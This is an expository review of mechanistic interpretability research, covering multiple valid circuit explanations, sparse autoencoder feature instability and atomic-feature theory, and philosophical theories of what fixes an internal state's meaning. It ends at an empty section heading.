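The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

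By contrast, training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the number fell as the gates increased from one to four and did not change significantly after that. The researchers roughly expected this, since computing more gates leaves a network with less spare capacity.

Other changes to training helped less. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the average total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

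Méloux and colleagues also tried more realistic data, training a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons. They could search only the small layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, it can be joined to any of the 3,209, so the whole network has at least that many. The problem therefore does not depend on artificial inputs, but the part they searched was no wider than the XOR network.

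Researchers can count almost all the explanations that meet the usual criteria in a small network, but no one can do this for a language model. These counts show that the criteria do not guarantee a single explanation. They cannot show how many explanations a language model has, because language models are much wider than these networks, which should increase the number, but also learn far more tasks, which should reduce it.

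### Evidence from language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 on the names task, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Their circuits consist of connections between the model's larger components rather than between single neurons. They mostly studied sheaves, circuits that can do the task with all other connections set to zero. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

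The two resulting sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and both chose the correct name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

They conclude that a model can have several separate mechanisms for one task, each active in normal use. Another of their results makes this less clear. When they removed the first sheaf and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 connections remained. The second sheaf can therefore do the task alone, but not when the 96 connections it shares with the first are missing and the rest of the model is running. Testing a sheaf alone also means setting 96% of the model's connections to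 zero, which may put the model in a state unlike any it normally enters. That test therefore shows that each sheaf can do the task, but not that the full model relies on it.

Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that only required copying a token seen earlier, varying how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits found with one kind of token generally worked on the others, even though the circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens also did little harm. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

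To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Removing components confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules, and the tests correctly identified different circuits with different functions. The researchers therefore suggest that circuit searches pick from a set of interchangeable circuits, and that different connections alone do not show different mechanisms. They did not examine token positions or features inside a component, where differences could still exist.

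Single neurons show a similar redundancy. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz then replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations on a question that asked only for the country, which often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, but Yavuz chose the cutoff between sure and unsure after seeing some of the results.

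### Sparsity and stricter tests

If many explanations pass, researchers could prefer the simplest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because rejecting a completely different explanation for having one more neuron seems arbitrary. In their experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation. Chen and colleagues found a sheaf for the names task with only three connections. None of the three was essential, since the search still found good sheaves whichever one they excluded.

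A stricter test can eliminate explanations that passed a lenient one. Swapping *P*, for example, rules out one reading of the XOR circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction requires more than a high IIA. An explanation has to account for all of the network's internal states, and researchers can leave a component out only if they show that it has no effect. Méloux and colleagues also recommend testing explanations against several criteria at once.

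Many studies select particular connections for a circuit but then test it with every outgoing connection from the components involved. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with testing only the selected connections. This stricter test showed which circuits really worked, but it still left many that worked equally well.

### When two interpretations are the same

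Another approach is to accept that many explanations will meet the criterion and group those that are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a rule for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes the network under some permitted alignment. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

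The rule can also be a matter of degree. The distance between two interpretations is the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations. To find it, we measure the distance from each implementation in one set to the nearest one in the other and keep the largest. We do the same in the other direction and take the larger of the two results. If the distance is zero, every implementation of either interpretation has implementations of the other at zero distance or arbitrarily close to it.

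The two readings of the XOR circuit use the same formula, so if the permitted alignments allow either neuron to be the NAND gate, the readings have the same implementations and count as equivalent under this rule. If each reading comes with a fixed assignment of gates to neurons, a network may implement one and not the other. We therefore have to decide which alignments to permit before we can use the rule to determine whether two explanations are the same. If we permit all alignments, then under the assumptions of the theorem by Sutter and colleagues, almost any network that does the task implements any algorithm for it.

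We also have to fix the level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if two models count as equivalent whenever they share an interpretation at some level, then any two models with the same outputs are equivalent. We can always describe a model as a single step from input to output, and at that level the two descriptions are identical. Once we fix a level, a circuit can have different interpretations at different levels, which Sun and Toneva accept as necessary for meaningful comparisons. But differences in level do not explain the XOR results, where all the competing interpretations were at the same level, with one logic gate per neuron.

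In practice, no one can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from activations. They make variants of two models by altering components that do not matter for the task. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same model than to those of a variant of the other model, judging closeness by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other. If the models share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time. With *p* as the share of comparisons in which it happens, the score, which they call congruity, is

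1 − |2*p* − 1|.

This is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when variants of the same model are always closer.

They tested congruity on models that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 models for each. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected broader similarity between algorithms.

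On the names task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. This result is weaker evidence than the first test, because nobody built these models to follow a known algorithm. Models in the same family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed.

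If congruity is reliable, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one. However, congruity does not provide the interpretation. Two models could have a congruity of 1 while a researcher still had thousands of candidate explanations for both.

### Can several explanations be acceptable?

Explanatory pluralists in the philosophy of science argue that we should not always expect a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues take this possibility seriously, noting that researchers could judge explanations by how well they help predict and control a network, and that several explanations could then be acceptable. In the dispute about dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues similarly defended their method partly on the grounds that it predicts and controls behaviour.

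Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways. The Lagrangian formulation describes a system by its positions and velocities, and the Hamiltonian formulation by its positions and momenta. For a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with position *x*, velocity *v* and momentum *p* = *mv*, the two central quantities are

*L* = ½*mv*² − ½*kx*² and *H* = *p*²/2*m* + ½*kx*².

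In Lagrange's equation, the rate of change of ∂*L*/∂*v* equals ∂*L*/∂*x*, which gives *m* d*v*/d*t* = −*kx*. Hamilton's equations are d*x*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* = *p*/*m* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*x* = −*kx*, which give the same law of motion. The two formulations make the same predictions, so no experiment can favour one over the other.

The comparison fits the two XOR formulas that treat the same neurons as opposite gates, since we can translate one into the other and they predict the same result for every swap. But it doesn't fit the two readings of *P*, which predict different results from a swap. At most one of those readings can be a correct account of how the circuit works, so a pluralist has no reason to keep both.

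If two circuits can each compute XOR alone, the claim that one can do so doesn't contradict the same claim about the other. The claims conflict only if a researcher presents each circuit as the only way the full network gets its answer, and the network may use both.

The purpose of the explanation also matters. A developer who only wants to predict a network's output on ordinary inputs can use either reading of *P*. But if the developer plans to change the network's behaviour by changing *P*, the wrong reading will lead them to expect the wrong result.

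## Is there a right level of detail for features?

The competing explanations of the XOR networks all worked at the same level of detail, but researchers who study a language model have to choose a level before they start. When a model reads about Albert Einstein, its activation might contain one feature for Einstein, or separate features for scientists, Germany and fame. If one of these ways of dividing the activation is correct, researchers could in principle list all of a model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who hoped that such a list would let them check that "a model will never lie".

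### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers often look for features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Each unit in the dictionary is a latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an SAE with two equations,

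*f* = *σ*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>) and *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

Here *x* is the model's activation, *f* lists how active each latent is, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The function *σ* sets most of the numbers in *f* to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active.

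Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many latents, and *λ* sets its strength. In a ReLU SAE, *S* is the sum of the numbers in *f*, known as the L1 norm. Researchers fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the numbers in *f* and lengthening the directions to compensate. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

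The researcher therefore chooses the dictionary size, the sparsity (through *λ* or *k*), the architecture, and the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights.

The penalty can also affect how the SAE divides an activation. For example, two different dictionaries of four latents can each exactly reconstruct the layer that outputs (*a*, *b*) in the matching task. In the first, the latents stand for *a* = 1, *a* = −1, *b* = 1 and *b* = −1. Two are active on each input, each with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2*λ*. In the second, each latent stands for one combination of *a* and *b*, with a direction such as (1, 1)/√2. Only one is active on each input, with a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41*λ*. The loss is therefore lower for the second dictionary, even though the algorithm for the matching task treats *a* and *b* as separate variables and we can change the network's answer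 by intervening on *b* alone.

### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger SAE, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues, whose small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. If splitting were the only change, a larger SAE would show the same features in finer detail.

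Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two trained on the larger Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a larger SAE improves a smaller one's reconstructions, they call it a novel latent, because it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it makes the reconstructions worse, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstructions now include it twice.

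In GPT-2, latents tended to be novel if their decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

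Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined features instead of splitting them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can represent a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one latent for each coloured shape, which makes it sparser because only one is active at a time, but its latents are less basic.

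Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They rebuilt the 49,152 directions of a large SAE from 2,304 "meta-latents", with an average of four active for each direction. The latent for Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

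The paper concludes that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. In a test of whether the parts were meaningful, a language model had to pick which of five latents matched a set of meta-latent descriptions. It was right 73% of the time, but the four wrong options were random latents, which makes the test fairly easy. Even if we can divide the Einstein direction into parts, the model may still have circuits that use it whole.

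### The same data with different seeds

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary deliberately, but they have no reason to prefer one random seed to another. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds, using the same layer of Pythia 160M and the same text in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to make the average similarity as high as possible, and counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

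Two SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs on Pythia reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its partner in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

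The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for larger values of *k*, and higher after longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gated SAEs, which also use an L1 penalty, were more stable than TopK SAEs too. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local minima in the loss where training can stop. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space, without assuming that the model uses those features.

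Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent reappeared in the other runs, again using a similarity of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. They also compared architectures, all with 16,384 latents:

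| Architecture | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Greater stability does not always mean worse reconstruction, since JumpReLU with 93 active latents was more stable than TopK with 80 and explained as much variance.

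Removing unstable latents affected reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

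Together, the directions of the unstable latents spanned much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE learns this same subspace but with different axes. They showed that this can happen in an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut, because the unstable directions there effectively filled about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and sharing such a large subspace doesn't narrow down the directions much.

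Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single training run is enough to predict much of a latent's stability. The best single predictor was crowding, which is the average similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded latents were more stable, which surprised the researchers because they had expected isolated directions to be the easiest to find again. They worried that a crowded latent might only be matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, but matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the second-best matches were not.

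In the same study, 64% of latents were stable with *k* = 64, 56% with *k* = 128 and 3% with *k* = 256. The layer has 512 neurons, so a code with 256 active latents is hardly sparse. The apparent stability of a model's features therefore depends heavily on the SAE's settings.

One response is to choose features that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE of the usual size from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But the features that recur are not necessarily the ones the model uses. In the matching task, an L1 penalty favours the four combinations of *a* and *b* whatever the seed, so every run could find those combinations and miss the two variables.

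### Can sparse coding have a unique answer?

Disagreement between SAEs might show only that SAEs are imperfect. Mathematicians have proved that, under some conditions, a layer has a unique sparse description. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) draws on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one when most of the long list is zeros. If at most *K* of *N* features are active at once and the layer combines them linearly, we can recover them from about a constant times *K* log(*N*/*K*) numbers. For a million features with 100 active at once, *K* log(*N*/*K*) is about 920, so a layer with a few thousand neurons might be large enough.

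This guarantee assumes that we already know the direction of every feature. In practice, researchers have to learn the directions too. They have proved that, under further conditions, sparse coding can identify the directions up to order and scale. An SAE may still fail to find them. Its encoder applies one matrix and a simple non-linear function, and O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2025 that this is not enough for optimal recovery. Klindt and colleagues suggest that this could explain why different SAEs learn different features. They also acknowledge that their own argument relies on a theorem that may not apply. The theorem shows that networks represent the variables behind their data linearly, but it assumes that a layer has as many neurons as there are variables. Researchers use sparse coding because they expect the layer to have fewer.

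Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the most direct case for a preferred level of detail. They compare dictionaries by size, which is the number of features, and by description length, which is the largest number of features needed for any input. Their theorem assumes that there is a dictionary of *M* "atomic" features such that

- every activation is a sum of at most *K* atomic directions with positive weights
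- no combination of up to 2*K* of these directions comes close to cancelling out
- any *K* atomic features can occur together, with enough variation in their strengths.

Any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly and avoids near-cancellation has a description length of at least *K*, or at least 2*K* if it has fewer than *M* features. If it has the same size and description length as the atomic dictionary, it contains the same features in a different order.

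The coloured shapes violate the third assumption, so they are not a counterexample, even though replacing six latents with nine reduces the description length from two to one. If blue and square could each be strong or weak, a single blue-square latent would fit only one ratio of their strengths, so it would no longer be enough. The assumption also requires that any two features can occur together, including red and blue, which is impossible if every object has only one colour.

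Many real features form hierarchies, which also violate the assumption. Text about jazz is always about music, so "jazz" never occurs without "music". The directions are then no longer unique, because a dictionary can add part of the music direction to the jazz direction and adjust the strengths to compensate. Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result for hierarchies. If the broad and narrow features are both common enough, a good enough SAE still has latents that are active at nearly the right times for each.

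They also prove that a dictionary with too few latents for all the atomic features should still recover the most common ones, if its sparsity is suitable. Larger dictionaries should keep these features and add rarer ones. Researchers can therefore test the theory without knowing what the atomic features are. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different sets of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

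The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. This happened with a feature for words beginning with "a". SAEs of intermediate size recovered it poorly because they had divided it into features for "ab", "ap" and so on, but the largest SAEs recovered it well. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, this dip in recovery disappeared. At least some splitting may therefore result from allowing too few active latents.

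These results are better than the 30% overlap in Llama would suggest, but the two studies are hard to compare because Paulo and Belrose required both encoder and decoder weights to match, while Peng and colleagues matched decoder directions and used models that summarise whole texts. About 30% of the directions also failed to persist. Peng and colleagues say that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that atomic features exist, and the experiments show only that a substantial part of an SAE's dictionary behaves as the theory predicts.

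Another way to choose a level of detail is to compare total description lengths, as Voita and Titov did for probes. This can reverse the preference for sparser dictionaries. Choosing one of nine coloured shapes takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Choosing one of three colours and one of three shapes takes the same number of bits, because log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = log₂ 9. The larger dictionary therefore doesn't shorten the description of each input, but it requires us to specify nine directions instead of six. If we ignored the size of the dictionary, we could give every input its own latent, which would reconstruct the data perfectly with one active latent per input but explain nothing.

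### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Even a unique description of the activations might not match how the model uses them. For example, a language model might represent a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace whose axes stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal is a particular combination of these attributes, so we can describe an activation in this subspace with one animal or with fifty attributes.

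Some of the model's circuits read the animal directions. One might look up facts about elephants, for example. Other circuits read the attributes. One that predicts allergic reactions might read furriness, and one that reads size might use the same direction for houses and economies as well as animals. If we describe the layer by animals, the elephant circuit has one input, but the size circuit has a thousand. If we describe it by attributes, the size circuit has one input and the elephant circuit has up to fifty.

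We cannot solve this by putting all 1,050 features in one dictionary with the values that the circuits read. Suppose there are only two attributes, and a bear has a size of 0.8 and a furriness of 0.6, so its activation is (0.8, 0.6). The bear direction with a strength of 1 fully reproduces this activation, and so do the two attributes together. If we add both descriptions, we get (1.6, 1.2), twice the activation. We could halve every strength, but then none of the strengths would equal the value a circuit reads, and both circuits would appear to depend on a mixture of animals and attributes.

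If each input mentions one animal, the theorem of Peng and colleagues favours the animal dictionary, which has a description length of 1. The attribute dictionary is smaller but needs up to fifty features for an input. By total description length, which also counts the dictionary itself, the better choice depends on the amount of data. The animal dictionary takes 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 numbers to write down, plus one number per input to name the animal. The attribute dictionary takes 50 × 50 = 2,500, plus up to fifty per input. If every input needs all fifty, the attribute dictionary gives the shorter total for up to about 970 inputs, and the animal dictionary does after that. Neither criterion depends on which directions the circuits read.

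One objection is that the attributes are more basic, because the model represents an elephant only as a set of attributes, such as its size and colour. Suppose we later train the model on a new attribute, such as an animal's score in Scrabble. Older circuits would still check for the old set and newer circuits for a slightly different one, so they would share no single elephant feature.

Defenders of the example reply that a direction can matter because circuits read it, even if we can build it from other directions. The objection's reasoning would also imply that only neurons are basic, since every direction is a combination of neurons. The defenders also note that the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. The two interfere only slightly, because each attribute typically makes up about 1/√50, or 0.14, of an animal's direction. The objection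 does show that calling something "the elephant feature" may hide differences between circuits, but it doesn't give us a single dictionary that makes every circuit simple.

### What reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's loss measures how well the SAE reconstructs an activation and how many latents it uses, but not how much each part of the activation affects the model's output.

Suppose the layer outputs (10*a*, *b*) and the later weights compensate for the stretch, so that the network uses *a* and *b* exactly as before. An SAE with only one latent can capture *a* and leave an average squared error of 1, or capture *b* and leave an error of 100. It will therefore learn *a*. If we stretched the second neuron instead, the SAE would learn *b*, although the network's output would be the same. The SAE would learn *a* from (10*a*, *b*) even if the later layers did not use *a*.

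A reconstruction loss favours directions along which activations vary a lot. Leaving out a feature that is present in a small fraction *p* of inputs with strength *s* adds roughly *ps*² to the average squared error. For a feature of strength 2, this is about 0.2 if the feature is present in one input in 20, but 0.0004 if it is present in one in 10,000. When latents are scarce, learning the common feature lowers the SAE's loss far more than learning the rare one, even if the rare one determines whether the model follows a dangerous instruction.

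This is consistent with the finding that SAEs recover common features first, and it complicates the finding that unstable latents matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2's predictions as well as on reconstruction, and the effect on predictions is a better guide to what the model uses. But they averaged over ordinary text, so a feature that matters a lot in a few situations could look unimportant.

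Researchers could also divide up the model's weights instead of its activations. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, for example, is used to find components that add up to the model's weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Ideally, each component would be a simple circuit, and researchers could see which directions it reads from and writes to. In the animal example, this could reveal both the elephant direction and the size direction, because the circuits would not all have to use the same dictionary. Researchers would still have to decide how finely to divide the weights and how to measure a component's simplicity.

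### The strong feature hypothesis

Paulo and Belrose credit Lewis Smith (2024) with the point that the hope of listing a model's features presupposes a unique, objective division into features. The strong feature hypothesis, which underlies this hope, is that a network computes entirely with features, each of which is a direction in activation space with one meaning that people can understand. A weaker hypothesis is only that networks represent some properties as directions. Researchers have good evidence for the weaker hypothesis, but finding many such directions does not show that a network computes with nothing else.

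Critics doubt that the world comes divided into simple concepts for a network to represent. We could treat "dog" as a simple concept and "greyhound" as a combination of "dog" and other features, or we could treat "dog" as a collection of breeds. A latent may also stand for something that makes sense only inside a computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and we could not work out what the counter means just by looking at the inputs that make it large. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that make it large, so they could miss such variables.

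A network can also act on knowledge that it does not store as a feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched hundreds of sequences of moves and found that the chosen move led to better positions. The program records its final choice, but it may have no internal state that represents the reason. Some tacit representation seems unavoidable, because if a program looks up a stored rule about how knights move, some other part has to apply the rule, and that part cannot always work by looking up a further rule. Tacit representation is a serious problem for the plan to check a model for dangerous goals by listing its features, because a model might pursue a goal without having a feature for it.

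Supporters could drop the requirement that people can understand every feature, or allow features with more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays. Both changes make the hypothesis easier to defend but harder to test. The theory of atomic features is a more promising reply because it makes predictions that could fail. Critics had pointed out that if a true set of features exists, large SAEs should converge on it, and that no one had found evidence of this. The 70% of directions that persisted in larger SAEs are some evidence of convergence, but they do not show that the shared features have clear meanings or that a list of them would be complete.

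Another reply is that SAEs can be useful even if the hypothesis is false. A researcher looking for examples of a worrying behaviour needs only some of the relevant features. Latents can also help divide inputs into cases. In the matching task, there are latents for the four combinations of *a* and *b*. If the network behaves the same way on all the inputs within each combination, a developer can test four cases instead of every possible set of shapes and faces. This is true even though the latents do not show that the network handles the two variables separately.

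## What fixes the meaning of an internal state?

Researchers who agree on a vehicle, such as one latent in a sparse autoencoder, may still disagree about its content. A well-known example is a latent that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. It became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that it also responded to indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages, and to images of the bridge.

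The latent could stand for the bridge itself, for famous landmarks, or for texts and images that mention or show the bridge. A developer who monitors a latent labelled "deception" has a similar problem, because the latent might stand for deception by the model or for any text about deception.

Templeton and colleagues also checked that the latent reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was in the input, although similar bridges or other sights in San Francisco might activate it weakly. In another test, they fixed the latent at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," instead of giving its usual reply that it had no physical form.

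### Correlation and the disjunction problem

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it correlates with. This is close to the most permissive of the three concepts that Baker and colleagues distinguish. It counts against "famous landmarks" as a description of the latent, because other landmarks do not produce the latent's strongest activations.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that correlation alone does not determine a state's content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies his argument to machine learning. Suppose that dogs cause a certain state in someone's brain, but a horse seen in poor light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the horse causes an error. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if that is what it means, the horse causes no error. Fodor called this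 the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

Suppose a photograph of a similar red bridge in Lisbon strongly activates the Golden Gate latent. Either the activation is a mistake, or the latent stands for "the Golden Gate Bridge, or a bridge in Lisbon that looks like it". Collecting more examples would not settle which, because we could add every apparent mistake to the list of things the latent stands for.

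Correlation also doesn't determine which of the steps from an object to a state the state represents. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image causes activity in the brain, so the brain state correlates with the dog, the light, and the image. The steps from the bridge to the latent include the people who saw the bridge, what they wrote about it, and the tokens that Claude received. People often write about the bridge when they are nowhere near it, so the latent correlates better with texts that mention the bridge than with the bridge's presence. If correlation alone determined what a state represents, the latent would be about texts.

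### Teleosemantics

Teleosemantic theories, developed by philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, try to allow for error by basing a state's content on its function. The heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so, and a state can likewise have the function of indicating dogs even when a horse triggers it. In the classical version, a state gets its function from evolution.

The standard example is the frog from the opening section, whose brain responds to small, dark, moving things. The frog snaps at flies, but also at a pellet that an experimenter throws past it. If a state meant whatever it correlates with, the state that triggers the snap would mean "small, dark, moving thing", and snapping at the pellet would not be an error. According to teleosemantics, the state's meaning depends on why the frog's ancestors kept it. It helped them eat, so it stands for flies or food,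 and it misrepresents the pellet.

Supporters of teleosemantics disagree about such cases. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that followers of one version, associated with Karen Neander, usually deny that a state misrepresents when the only problem is in the environment. On their view, the frog's visual system worked properly even though the experimenter supplied the wrong object.

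A language model did not evolve, but training might play the same role as natural selection. Beckmann and Queloz endorse this suggestion because training keeps internal states that have useful effects. If they are right, Claude's training kept the bridge direction because that direction helped predict text about the Golden Gate Bridge. The Lisbon photograph then causes an error, and we can reject the reading with "or".

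But natural selection works on a population of organisms, while training adjusts a single network, so someone who ties function to reproduction could reject the comparison. Harding points out that developers also select between models, since less successful ones soon fall out of use. Training usually has several stages with different objectives, so even if training is selection, we have to decide which stage gave a state its function.

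Donald Davidson's Swampman is a more general challenge to theories based on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a person. Swampman walks and talks as the person would, but since he has no history, his brain states have no functions and, on the classical theory, no content. If a random number generator happened to produce Claude's exact weights, every probe and intervention would give the same results as on the real Claude, but on the same theory the bridge latent would stand for nothing. A teleosemanticist therefore has to accept that no experiment on a saved set of weights can by itself establish what a latent represents.

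### What explains success

Nicholas Shea (2018) keeps the idea of function but lets functions come from more kinds of history. On his account, a system's task is to produce an outcome that it reaches reliably and that has been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. A state represents a condition if its relation to that condition helps explain how the system succeeds at its task. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but holds that Swampman would acquire it by learning from feedback.

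Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses the example of a frog to show how explaining successful behaviour narrows down what an internal state represents. Frogs kept snapping at small black flying things because these were flies, or were nutritious, and not because they were small and black. This explanation does not settle whether the frog's state represents flies or nutritious things.

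Shea's account also counts against the view that the Golden Gate latent represents famous landmarks in general. To tell a user what colour the Golden Gate Bridge is, Claude has to distinguish it from the Brooklyn Bridge and the Eiffel Tower. If the latent indicated only that the text was about some landmark, it would not help explain how Claude gets the colour right. But whether the latent represents the bridge itself or text about the bridge depends on what Claude's task is.

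### Text or world?

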